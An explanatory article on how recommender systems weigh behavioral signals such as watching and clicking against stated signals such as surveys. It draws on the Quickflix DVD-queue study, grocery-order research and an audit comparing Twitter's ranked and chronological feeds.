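# What people say they want and what they watch: stated and behavioral signals in recommender systems

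## What is the gap between what people say they want and what they watch?

A recommender system is software that chooses which films, videos or posts a person sees on a service such as Netflix, YouTube or Facebook, and in what order. It uses two kinds of evidence about what the person prefers. *Behavioral signals* come from what people do, such as clicking on a video, watching it for twenty minutes or returning the next day. *Stated signals* come from what people say in survey answers, star ratings or written requests. When the two favor different items, the people who build the system have to decide how much weight to give each.

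A Netflix subscriber might save a documentary about the history of antibiotics to My List, the service's watch list, on Sunday afternoon, then scroll past it on Thursday evening and watch a comedy to the end. A recommender has to decide what to learn from both actions.

The obvious explanation, which may be right, is that she likes comedies. She might also like documentaries just as much but have been tired on Thursday or had company. Perhaps she saved the film as a bookmark and never meant to watch it that week. A list can hold 2,000 titles, according to Netflix's *How to use 'My List'*, so saving a title is weak evidence that she intends to watch it. Or perhaps she did mean to watch it, would still say so on Friday, and slightly regrets watching the comedy.

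Netflix uses both what members save and what they watch. *A User Guide to Netflix's New TV Experience* (Netflix, 2025) says that recommendations respond when members rate a title, watch a trailer or add a show to My List. So a member who saves a documentary on Sunday and watches a comedy on Thursday should see a few more documentaries and more comedies. The guide does not give the weight of a save relative to a finished film, but Netflix does rank another stated signal below viewing. New members can pick a few titles they like, and Netflix's help page on recommendations says that their viewing will then "supersede" those picks, with recent viewing counting for more than old. The same page gives the aim as predicting what a member is most likely to watch, so the comedy she watched is almost by definition better evidence than the documentary she saved.

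### How a recommender orders what it could show

Large services follow broadly the same sequence. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, describes this sequence for short videos. The system gathers reels from accounts the user follows and reels similar to ones she has recently interacted with. A lightweight model cuts these to between 10 and 100. Further models predict how long she would watch each remaining reel, whether she would like it, and whether she would ask to see less of that kind. The system then combines the predictions into one score per reel and sorts the reels by score.

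A feed needs several predictions because people respond to posts in several ways. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), an account of Facebook's feed by three of the company's managers, illustrates this with an imaginary user called Juan. He may be more likely to "like" a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. Ranking by likes and ranking by comments would put the two posts in opposite orders, so Facebook needs a rule for combining the predictions.

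That rule is the *ranking formula*, and its core is normally a weighted sum. X, formerly Twitter, gives the formula for its "For You" feed in the description that accompanies its published code, which it updated in May 2026:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user takes action *i* on this post. X lists fifteen actions. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that is likely to get its author blocked ranks lower.

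In practice, a full formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop of academics and staff from seven large platforms. The weighted sum is still the part to understand, because its probabilities and weights come from different places. Models learn to predict the probabilities from users' past behavior, while the platform sets the weights. When Twitter released its formula in 2023, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, that the code did not include the weights, which Twitter stored separately because it changed them so often.

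### What the platforms measure

*Engagement* is an action that a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching for some minutes. *Retention* is whether and how often a user chooses to come back to the platform. Both are behavioral signals. When the subscriber finishes the comedy, she engages with that film, but when she opens Netflix again on Friday, her return counts as retention and can't be credited to any single film. A platform can therefore count engagement item by item, but it needs large, long experiments to measure how a change in the formula affects retention.

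Stated signals include surveys and user controls. An *item-level survey* asks a sample of users about one item, such as whether a video was worth their time. A *user-level survey* asks about the service as a whole or someone's recent experience of it. For example, YouTube has asked people whether their homepage had too many clickbait videos that day. A *user control* is a setting or button that changes what the user will see in future, such as "see less like this", a block or a muted word. YouTube's help page on recommendations lists most of these measures, including watch history, likes, the "Not interested" button, and surveys that ask viewers to rate videos so that the system can capture "satisfaction, not just watch time".

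Everyone who uses a platform leaves a record of behavior, but the platform surveys a small fraction of users about a small fraction of items. To use the survey answers in ranking, it trains a model to predict how a given user would answer about a given item. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is no different in principle from predicting a click. The predicted answer can then be included in the ranking formula alongside the predicted click, with its own weight.

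### Want items, should items and the pull of the present

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) uses two terms from research on self-control that help explain why someone would plan to watch a documentary and end up watching a comedy. A *should item* is one that people value mainly for its longer-term benefit, and a *want item* is one that they value mainly for immediate pleasure. Vegetables and ice cream are the standard examples, and the paper's film examples are history documentaries and action blockbusters. Most films fall somewhere between the two extremes.

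*Present bias* is relevant to the gap between what people say they want and what they watch. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) describes it as assigning disproportionately greater value to the present than to the future. Because immediate rewards get extra weight, people choose differently for now than they do for later.

As an invented example, suppose the documentary gives the subscriber 2 units of enjoyment on the evening she watches it and 6 units of benefit afterwards, while the comedy gives 5 units on the evening and 1 afterwards. Suppose also that she counts anything in the future at half its value. On Sunday both films lie in the future, so she halves everything. The documentary comes to 4 and the comedy to 3, and she saves the documentary. On Thursday she counts the evening's enjoyment in full and halves only the later benefit. The documentary now comes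 to 2 + 3 = 5 and the comedy to 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, so she watches the comedy, even though her beliefs about the films haven't changed. If her bias were milder and she counted the future at more than 0.6 of its value, she would choose the documentary on Thursday too.

Milkman and colleagues found a pattern in the records of an Australian DVD rental service that fits this account. But the account is only one explanation for a Thursday like hers. Even without any bias, a hard day at work could make her value the comedy more, and her viewing record would look the same.

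Recommenders mostly ignore this difficulty and rely on *revealed preference*, the assumption that people's choices show their preferences. *Compass* (2026), a paper on aligning social media feeds with what users say they want, traces the practice of learning from clicks, watch time and likes to this idea in economics. Some evidence supports the assumption. Cunningham and colleagues describe long-running experiments at several platforms in which people with roughly chronological feeds spent much less time on the platform, and returned less, than people whose feeds were ranked largely by predicted engagement. So engagement data do identify items that people will return for.

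Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that what people consume doesn't always reveal what they want. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl, in which case refilling it makes things worse. If the bowl held salad, the host could refill it without this worry. Their formal model gives each user an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and it treats the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

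### A toy ranking

Return to the two films and give the recommender one behavioral prediction and one stated one. It predicts a probability of 0.2 that the subscriber will watch the documentary if it appears at the top of her screen, and of 0.8 that she would call it worth her time if a survey asked. For the comedy the figures are 0.7 and 0.3. Set the weight on watching to 1 and call the weight on the survey answer *w*:

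documentary = 0.2 + 0.8*w*

comedy = 0.7 + 0.3*w*

When *w* is 0, the recommender ranks by watching alone, and the comedy scores 0.7 to the documentary's 0.2. At *w* = 0.5 the comedy still leads, 0.85 to 0.6. The two films tie at 1.0 when *w* = 1, and the documentary leads at any higher *w*. At *w* = 2, the documentary scores 1.8 and the comedy 1.3.

The predictions may all be accurate. She would watch the comedy, and she would call the documentary worth her time. More data would make the four probabilities more precise but would not determine *w*, which is a judgment about how far the recommender should defer to what she chooses to watch on Thursday and how far to what she says when asked.

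The choice of *w* matters only where the signals disagree. A nature series with 0.75 for watching and 0.85 for the survey would beat both films at every value of *w*. The size of *w* also means little apart from the survey question. The films tie when *w* equals the gap between them on watching divided by the gap on the survey, here 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. If the question were so easy to agree with that the documentary got 0.9 and the comedy 0.8, the tie would move to *w* = 5, and a platform using *w* = 2 would show the comedy first.

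Platforms want to choose *w* by trying different values and keeping the one that brings the most people back. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for doing this. Experiments can test only a few sets of weights, and hidden differences between users distort estimates from ordinary usage data. Even with a reliable method, the platform would still be favoring behavior over stated preferences, because retention is itself a behavioral signal. Facebook described the opposite approach in 2021. On how the company could measure whether a post creates long-term value for a person, Lada and colleagues wrote, "We ask them." Facebook then used the survey answers to work out which actions should count for more, so predicted likes and comments served as ways to approximate those answers.

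*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) puts the same problem into an equation. For any behavior, the prediction *y* is a sum of four parts:

*y* = *v* + *b* + *ξ* + *e*

The term *v* is the item's true value to the user, *b* is the user's bias toward engaging with it in that particular way, *ξ* is noise from limited data, and *e* is the effort the item's producer puts into provoking the behavior. The comedy's 0.7 could be mostly *v*, but some of it could be *b*, the ease of pressing play on something light, and some could be *e*, a well-chosen thumbnail. A weight on watching rewards all of these. The split depends on the meaning of true value, which the paper defines as how the user would value the item upon reflection. This is close to a *considered preference*, meaning what a person endorses on reflection, outside the moment of temptation. Someone who holds that a choice is a preference would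 move most of *b* into *v*, and much of the problem would disappear.

### Saying something and intending something

The distinction between stated and behavioral evidence is separate from the distinction between wants and shoulds. The first depends on how the platform got the evidence, and the second on what moved the person. The toy numbers make it easy to confuse the two by treating stated signals as evidence of long-term intentions and behavioral signals as evidence of impulses.

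| | Mostly an immediate pull | Mostly a longer-term intention |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavioral** | Finishing the comedy; pausing over a lurid headline; liking a joke mid-scroll | Saving the documentary; registering for an event |
| **Stated** | Answering that a reel was funny; asking for "something light tonight" | Answering that a video was worth the time; pressing "see less like this" on clickbait |

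Likes are hard to classify as either stated or behavioral signals. Tapping the heart seems closer to saying than doing, because the user is knowingly giving a verdict. Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless class likes as engagement, because user controls directly change what appears in the feed, whereas a like is a social gesture that other people can see. Either way, a like takes a fraction of a second, so it may not reflect much thought even though it is explicit.

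Behaviors also vary in how deliberate they are. Narayanan distinguished actions such as retweeting from implicit ones such as dwelling, which means pausing on a post while scrolling. He was glad that Twitter's 2023 formula seemed to leave dwelling out, since he expected a feed that optimizes for it to fill with trash that people cannot help staring at. X's May 2026 list includes a predicted dwell, but the description gives no weight for it. Participants in the workshop thought that "high-intent" actions, such as bookmarking an item or following its producer, tend to be more informative about whether a user will stay with a platform. Their view is based on practitioners' experience, and the paper cites no published experiment on bookmarks.

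Keeping these distinctions separate changes what to expect from a ranking formula. Instagram has surveyed people on whether a reel was entertaining or funny. If that question replaces "worth my time" in the toy ranking, with 0.9 for the comedy and 0.4 for the documentary, the comedy leads at every weight, even though half the formula is a stated signal. If the formula instead drops surveys and adds a predicted probability of saving, 0.5 for the documentary and 0.1 for the comedy, the documentary leads once the weight on saving passes 1.25, even though every signal is behavioral.

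How much a save can reveal is open to dispute. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a system cannot infer second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, from behavioral data at all. Its example, taken from the philosophers Schuster and Lazar, is a person who falls for clickbait but would rather not be the kind of person who does. The saved documentary weakens the claim a little, because the subscriber chose it when she was not deciding between it and a comedy for that evening. But the save records only a plan to watch one film. If she also wished she were less drawn to comedies on weeknights, she could not record that in My List.

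## Do people queue better films than they watch?

A saved documentary would be more useful evidence to a recommender if people regularly saved one kind of film and watched another. The belief that they do dates to a 1999 laboratory experiment, and the first field test of that belief used records from an Australian DVD rental company.

### Choosing films together or one at a time

Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, had people make a series of real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films, either all at once, so that they would see many of the films only after a delay, or one at a time. The researchers treated highbrow films as virtues, which have a small downside now and a large reward later, and lowbrow films as vices, which have a small reward now and a large downside later. This distinction is harsher than the one between should and want items, since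 it is hard to say what large downside follows from watching an action film.

The researchers expected people who chose in advance to pick more highbrow films, because present bias would affect those choices less. They also expected those people to pick a more mixed set of films. Both predictions held, and they held again in an experiment where people chose between instant-win lottery tickets and entries in a later prize draw.

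Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, found that people who choose several goods together for future use pick more variety than people who choose each one just before using it. This makes the film result harder to interpret, because a taste for variety can add highbrow films to a list without any weakness of will. Suppose someone would pick a thriller on each of three evenings if she decided that evening. If she has to choose all three in advance, she might swap one for a documentary because three thrillers look monotonous on a list. Her share of highbrow films rises from zero to a third, though the value she places on each film does not change from day to day. For someone who would pick three documentaries on the night, a taste for variety would put a thriller on the advance list, which present bias would not do.

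A rental queue allows a cleaner comparison. The renter has already picked both films, and the only question is which she plays first.

Some renters noticed the resemblance before anyone had data. In *More on Netflix* (2004), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, a subscriber joked that the service replicated the film experiment so well that its customers must be unwitting participants. A reader replied that he and his wife had quit Netflix for the reasons the post described and now usually rented one vice and one virtue together. Two newspapers and a business magazine made similar guesses in 2006, but Milkman and colleagues point out that none offered evidence.

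### Three discs and a queue

Quickflix was the second-largest online DVD rental company in Australia. Customers on its most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee to keep three films at home for as long as they liked. Each customer had a queue, an ordered list of films she wanted to rent. When she returned a disc, Quickflix mailed her the highest-ranked film on the list that it had in stock. Milkman and colleagues obtained the daily records for March to June 2006, which covered 4,474 customers on this plan and 101,545 rentals, about 23 per customer. Customers kept a disc for 12 days on average.

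Under this arrangement, a customer ranks the films in her queue well before she watches them, but chooses among the three discs at home on the night she watches one. If present bias affects the choice on the night more than the ranking, we would expect customers to keep "should" films at home longer than "want" films, and to return a pair of films out of order more often when they queued the "should" film ahead of the "want" film.

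To test this, Milkman and colleagues had to measure how much of a should each film was. They used ratings from an earlier project in which 145 paid American volunteers each rated 60 films from 1 to 7 on two scales, one for how much the film was a want and one for how much it was a should. A film's *should-minus-want score* is its should rating minus its want rating. Volunteers whose ratings came closest to the average earned a bonus, which might have encouraged them to guess the common opinion, so the researchers also paid five assistants a flat fee to rate the films. The two sets of scores agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.68.

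Only 500 of the 17,258 films in the Quickflix catalog had been rated. To estimate scores for the rest, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted a film's score from its genre, age, official classification, average subscriber rating and a few other facts. Being a documentary added 1.95 points to the predicted score and being a drama added 0.48, while being a comedy subtracted 0.83 and being a horror film subtracted 1.01. The regression explained 44% of the variation in scores among the 500 rated films. Across the whole catalog, the highest predicted score was for *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning Australian documentary from 1942 about the war in Papua New Guinea, and the lowest was for *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film from 1991.

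So the score is a prediction about a type of film, based on the opinions of volunteers whose average age was 25. Nobody asked the Quickflix customers which of their films they felt they ought to watch. The should and want ratings were also only weakly opposed, with a correlation of −0.22, so many films could be high on both scales or low on both.

### How large the effect was

Customers kept a film about 2% longer, or about six hours on a 12-day rental, when it scored one standard deviation further toward the should end of the scale. The estimate compares rentals by the same customer, so it would not be skewed if slow customers happened to prefer documentaries. It also adjusts for the film's length, its place in the queue and the time of year. The large number of rentals makes the estimate precise, and there is little doubt that the effect exists.

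Milkman and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with two films near opposite ends of the scale. They estimate that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* 17% longer, or about a day and a half, than *Alien vs. Predator*, a science-fiction thriller with one of the lowest scores in the catalog. At 2% per standard deviation, the two films must be more than seven standard deviations apart, whereas the difference between two films that a customer rented in a row had a standard deviation of only 1.2.

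The results by genre are weaker than the examples suggest. In a separate regression on each film's attributes, customers kept documentaries about 1% longer than otherwise similar films, but the difference was not statistically significant. They returned comedies 1.5% sooner, which was a significant difference. Together, these estimates imply that customers kept a documentary about seven hours longer than a comedy. The largest genre effect was for foreign films, which customers kept 5% longer, even though volunteers had not clearly rated them as shoulds. Customers also kept music films 3.5% longer, and volunteers had rated those near neutral. Perhaps customers save subtitled films for evenings when they can give them their full attention, rather than putting them off because they are improving.

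To test the prediction about order, the researchers assembled 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. They included a pair only if the first film stood higher in her queue and the second reached her before Quickflix got the first one back. Customers returned 1,478 of these pairs, about 12%, in reverse order. The rate was 13.3% when the first film was more of a should film than the second and 11.3% when it was less of one. After adjusting for film length and each customer's own habits, the gap was 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.7. By another measure, each extra standard deviation of should in the first film added 0.8 points to the chance of a reversal.

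Most reversals evidently have little to do with wants and shoulds. Renters swapped the pair about 11 times in 100 even when they had queued the more tempting film first, presumably for ordinary reasons such as a friend coming round. When they had queued the worthier film first, the rate was 13 in 100.

The true effect on order is probably somewhat larger than the estimate. In some pairs, the later disc must have arrived after the customer had watched the earlier one, so she could not have reversed the order, and including those pairs dilutes the result. When Milkman and colleagues looked only at popular titles, the estimate for reversals rose by nearly 80% and the estimate for holding time by over 30%.

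They also ran the holding-time analysis separately for each of the 3,915 customers with enough rentals. A higher should score went with longer holding for 55% of them and with shorter holding for the rest. If the score were unrelated to holding time for every customer, about 50% of the estimates would be positive by chance. With about 26 rentals per person, the individual estimates are noisy, and a faint tendency in everybody could produce the same figure as a strong tendency in a tenth of them. The 55% figure therefore doesn't show what share of customers are present-biased.

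The average effect in these customer-by-customer analyses was larger, at 4.7% longer holding and 5.8 points more reversals per standard deviation. The increase in holding time is still only about half a day. The reversal average covers only the 818 of 3,079 customers who had reversed often enough for the researchers to calculate an effect, so it overrepresents people who reverse. Counting the other customers as zero lowers the average to roughly 1.5 points.

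The effect on holding time shrank with experience. Each standard deviation increase in a film's should score added about 2.9% to the holding time for customers one standard deviation below the average number of rentals since the start of the year, about 2% for those at the average, and about 1.3% for those one standard deviation above it. The effect on reversals also shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount.

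### Other reasons to leave a film on the shelf

Milkman and colleagues think it unlikely that customers keep should films longer because they like them better and want to watch them twice or lend them to friends. Should films were slightly less popular than want films, and controlling for popularity left the main result unchanged. Popularity is an indirect check, since it measures how many people order a film rather than how much they enjoy it. In their regression on film attributes, which is a better check, a film's average rating from subscribers had no detectable relation to how long customers kept it.

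The mood explanation is harder to dismiss. Someone may rarely want to watch a war documentary but be very glad to have one at home when she does. In that case, keeping the disc for weeks is sensible and doesn't show a failure of self-control.

Milkman and colleagues answer that the effect shrank as customers gained experience. If keeping should films were a sensible policy, they argue, customers would have no reason to drop it as they learned how the service worked, whereas procrastinators might learn to correct themselves. They add that experienced customers did not rent fewer should films, so the effect did not shrink because people gave up on documentaries. This argument has some force, but customers could also learn other things from experience. They might get better at picking documentaries they will actually play, or discover that Quickflix takes only about two days to replace a disc,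 so they have less need to hold one in reserve.

The researchers also surveyed 121 people, recruited through the polling firm Zoomerang, who had at some point rented a should film before a want film but returned the want film first. Asked why, 64.5% said the want film was more appealing when they chose what to watch. Another 31.4% said they were saving the should film for when they were in the mood, and 4.1% said they had liked the should film so much more that they kept it longer.

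The survey is strong evidence against the idea that people keep "should" films, the ones they feel they ought to watch, because they love them. It is weaker evidence on whether the cause is present bias or mood. Milkman and colleagues classify the most common answer as procrastination, but a tired person with no present bias could give the same answer. They acknowledge that the mood answer is also ambiguous, since a procrastinator who keeps expecting to be in the mood later could give it.

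### What a returned disc leaves out

All of these results use the date a disc was returned as a substitute for the date it was watched. A customer could watch *Kokoda Frontline* on the first night and return it a week later, or return it unwatched, and Quickflix would record an ordinary rental either way. Milkman and colleagues treat a film's place in the queue as an explicit preference, but this evidence is also imperfect. A customer might add films as she hears about them, in which case the order would mostly reflect when she heard of each one.

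No one asked the customers how they felt afterwards, either. Read and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether people come closer to what they "really" want by choosing ahead or by choosing at the time. Holding times can't answer that question. Other field studies of present bias have measured loss better. Milkman and colleagues cite one of gym members who bought flat-fee contracts when they would have saved money by paying per visit. Their loss can be counted in money, but a renter who watched the thriller on Tuesday and the documentary on Friday may have lost nothing.

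The study also compares two behavioral signals, the order in which a customer queued her films and the order in which she returned them. It contains no customer ratings or requests, so it can't show that people misreport what they like.

### Groceries ordered ahead

The same three researchers found a similar pattern in food, and it was also small. In *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010) analyzed over a million orders that customers of a North American online grocer placed in 2005 for delivery one to five days later. They had 154 people rate the grocer's 117 food and household categories as wants and shoulds, and they compared each customer's orders with that customer's other orders.

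Among orders placed two to five days ahead, each extra day raised the share of spending on fresh food by 0.24 percentage points (about 37 cents on an average order of $155) and lowered the share on treats by 0.04 points (about 7 cents). So a customer who ordered five days ahead instead of two would spend about a dollar more on fresh food and 20 cents less on treats.

Most customers ordered only a day ahead, and their orders did not fit the pattern. They contained slightly more should items and slightly fewer want items than orders placed two days ahead, though the difference was never significant. To look for a reason, the researchers asked 230 people to imagine ordering for tomorrow, two days ahead or five days ahead. Those imagining an order for tomorrow listed more food for specific meals, which respondents said was more likely to be a should than food for stocking the pantry. If that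 is right, planning a particular meal can offset some of the temptation to order treats.

The cause of the main pattern is uncertain too. Someone who orders five days ahead may be having an organized week in which she would have bought more vegetables anyway. Milkman and colleagues say they can't separate that explanation from a conflict between impulse and intention. They are equally cautious about their finding that customers spent about 2% less for each extra day of lead time, and suggest that people may know better what they need for tomorrow. Milkman interpreted the spending result more boldly in the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton: "the more immediate the gratification, the more freely we spend."

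No customer in this study was choosing something to eat immediately, so it compares choices for the near future with choices for slightly later. It has the same authors and item-scoring method as the Quickflix study, which makes it a useful extension but not an independent replication.

### The claim in the press

TechRadar, a technology news site, covered the Quickflix study in an article titled *DVD renters choose high brow but watch low brow*. It reported that the researchers had "proved" that everyone loves a bad film, and that most users ranked documentaries and world cinema near the top of their preferences and thrillers and romantic comedies near the bottom.

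Milkman and colleagues found that customers were about as likely to put the less worthy film first as the worthier one. In the pairs they examined, the more "should" film came first 6,019 times and the less "should" film came first 5,945 times. The average difference in score between the films rented first and next was −0.001 standard deviations. "Want" films were also slightly more popular as rentals.

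Present bias predicts only that "should" films will look relatively better in advance than on the night, and the small excess of reversals fits that. It doesn't require people to queue better films than they watch. The popular version of the claim does require people to plan to watch highbrow films and then abandon them, but these customers rented both kinds in no particular order and kept the highbrow ones slightly longer. Even when a customer had queued the more "should" film of a pair first, she returned the two in the planned order about 87% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how often people kept to their plans, since some customers had no chance to reverse the order, but it still leaves little support for the popular version.

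INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, said in a 2009 press release, *DVD Rental Companies Forecast How Long Customers Will Retain Movies*, that services like Netflix could use the difference between highbrow and lowbrow films to predict how long customers would keep them. The gain would be slight, because nine in ten Quickflix rentals lasted between 4 and 32 days, and a six-hour difference is almost no help in predicting the length of any one rental. TechRadar suggested that companies may need more copies of worthy films. On the main estimate, a company that needs 50 copies of one film would need about 51 of an equally popular film that is one standard deviation further toward "should".

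Applying these findings to a streaming watch list requires extrapolation, and there are reasons to expect a larger gap there. A Quickflix customer who ignored a documentary tied up one of her three places, which put some pressure on her to watch it or send it back. On a given night, it competed with the two other films she had at home, which she had also chosen in advance. A Netflix subscriber can leave a documentary on My List for years without giving anything up, and on any evening it competes with the whole catalog. But saving a film is also a weaker commitment than queueing one was, since a Quickflix customer had at least accepted that the disc would arrive.

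## Does engagement ranking show people what they say they want on social media?

To compare what people watch with what they say they want, researchers need more than rental records. They have to ask people about both the items a recommender picked for them and the items they would have seen without it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this for Twitter (now X) in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

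### An audit of Twitter's feed

The researchers recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a website where people do online tasks for pay. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked Twitter timeline while hiding the page so they wouldn't see the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed, which form a *reverse-chronological* timeline. This timeline depends on whom people follow and when those accounts tweet, so comparing it with the ranked one helps separate the effect of ranking from people's own choice of accounts.

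That separation matters because people may have chosen the content they see. For example, Milli and colleagues note that studies found people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

Participants answered questions about the roughly twenty tweets on the two lists, in random order. To measure stated preference, the survey named each tweet's author and asked participants whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like that one. A yes scored 1, indifference 0 and a no −1.

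Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations of the answers about the chronological timeline. Answers run from −1 to 1, so a standard deviation can't be much more than one point, and the gap is at most about what we would see if three tweets in every hundred changed from a "no" to a "yes". The gap is probably real (p = 0.022), but it is very small for a system designed to choose tweets for each person.

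The result reversed for tweets that participants marked as political or social, where they wanted the ranked tweets less than the chronological ones. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to at most nine tweets in a hundred changing from "yes" to "no". Since the overall result was positive, ranking must have done better on the other tweets. If a quarter of the tweets were political, for instance, the rest would need an advantage of roughly 0.14 standard deviations. So Twitter's ranking seems to have been modestly better than chronological order at choosing nonpolitical tweets, such as those about sports and hobbies or jokes, and worse at choosing political ones.

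Participants also judged that the writers of political tweets Twitter ranked highly expressed more anger than the writers of chronological political tweets, by 0.75 standard deviations, the largest effect the researchers report. The ranked timeline as a whole had more partisan tweets and more hostility toward the *out-group*, the political side the reader does not belong to, than the chronological timeline, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants said the ranked tweets left them feeling worse about that side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

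Ranked tweets led participants to report more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, with happiness up 0.12 standard deviations and anger up 0.27. The researchers had predicted that happiness would rise and the other three would fall, because platforms test their formulas for retention and cheerful users seem likelier to return. A formula that favors strong reactions of any kind would raise all four emotions.

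How much the political result shows depends on the survey question. A participant who says she doesn't want "tweets like" an angry post on immigration might be rejecting the subject, the tone or the author, and she might still be glad to have read that one tweet. The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, and everyone in it was willing to install a browser extension. A ranked feed can also include posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, so some of the difference may come from unfamiliar authors rather than from the order of posts by familiar ones.

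### A timeline built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to simulate a third timeline. For each participant, they took the twenty or so tweets she had rated, sorted them by her answers and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked timeline, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

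Nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets that would have annoyed the reader. The new timeline had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacking the reader's own side, but the share attacking the other side stayed about the same. The researchers also found no significant difference between this timeline and Twitter's in how tweets made readers feel about either side.

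They therefore warn that ranking by stated preference could show people more content they agree with. The warning is tentative because the simulation could choose only from about twenty tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement formula. Participants might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had contained more of them, and a platform choosing from thousands of posts might find some.

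The researchers also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the out-group. With only three possible answers and twenty tweets, ties are common, so this small change could affect the ranking considerably. It greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. However, the rule reflects the researchers' view that less hostility is better, so the improvement can't be credited to users' answers alone.

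An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate than other kinds of group preference. If so, ranking by stated preference would remove some biases from a feed but leave partisanship, which many people endorse on reflection.

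### The evidence from time spent

Defenders of engagement ranking can point to much larger experiments. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one during the 2020 American election. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, interpreted the drop as a sign that the platforms had become less compelling.

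Twitter's evidence covers a longer period. From 2016 it kept a *holdback group*, users whom a company leaves on an older version of a product to measure the effect of the new one. This group had chronological feeds and saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. If novelty or annoyance at a sudden change had caused the difference, we would expect it to fade over several years.

In a shorter Facebook test from 2018, time spent on a partly chronological feed was down only 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. The tests differ in design, so the gap between 3% and 20% can't be attributed to the tests' lengths alone, but the continuing fall suggests that brief tests understate how much ranking affects usage.

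The simplest interpretation is that people prefer ranked feeds, because they used the app less without ranking even though the app and their friends stayed the same. This is revealed preference for the whole feed, and it has an advantage over clicks on single posts. Someone can click on a lurid headline without thinking, whereas using an app less for three months involves many separate decisions about whether to open it.

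But the chronological feeds in these experiments removed more than engagement predictions. The platforms' ordinary formulas also push down spam, clickbait and unreliable sources. When Meta replaced its formulas with chronological order, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Facebook, that share went from about 3% of what people saw to about 5%, judging by the comparison-group figures reproduced in an analysis by Tom Cunningham (2023), who was also the lead author of the workshop report. Some of the drop in time spent may therefore come from losing these filters. The experiments also changed only what participants read, so they did not measure what would happen if the people writing posts had to adapt too.

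### Why each side can cite its own evidence

Meta and Twitter compared ranked and chronological feeds by how much people used the whole feed, while Milli and colleagues compared them by whether people wanted each post in a small part of it. Both results can be true of the same person. Suppose a woman reads 100 posts a day on a ranked feed and 80 on a chronological one, and would say she wants about half the posts on either. A defender of ranking can say that it got her to read more, and a critic can say that it didn't raise the proportion of posts she wanted.

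The measures conflict most directly on political posts, which are a small part of many feeds. In the comparison group for the 2020 experiments, political content made up about 14% of what people saw on Facebook and 5% on Instagram. A formula could choose political posts badly and still increase total time spent, because its choices among the other 86% or 95% of posts would affect the total much more. So the time-spent figures don't show whether people want the political posts they get, and the Twitter audit's findings on political posts don't show that ranking as a whole fails users. The audit's overall result slightly favors ranking.

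The harder disagreement is over what extra time on a platform shows about what people want. Milli and colleagues interpret the gap between Twitter's internal results and their own as evidence that the ranking formula satisfied revealed preferences but not stated ones. An economist might answer that time spent is better evidence than a survey answer because people give up other uses of that time. People may also tell a survey that they dislike political anger because that is the respectable thing to say. This objection has some force, but it doesn't easily explain why participants objected more to the political tweets Twitter had ranked than to those in the chronological list. If they were only giving the respectable answer about politics, they should have given it for both. A defender of the objection would have to argue that the ranked tweets were angrier and so prompted more answers of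 that kind.

A better experiment would assign people to different feeds for months and repeatedly ask whether they were satisfied. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. Feeds may matter little to how people feel about their lives, or user-level surveys may be too noisy to show the difference.

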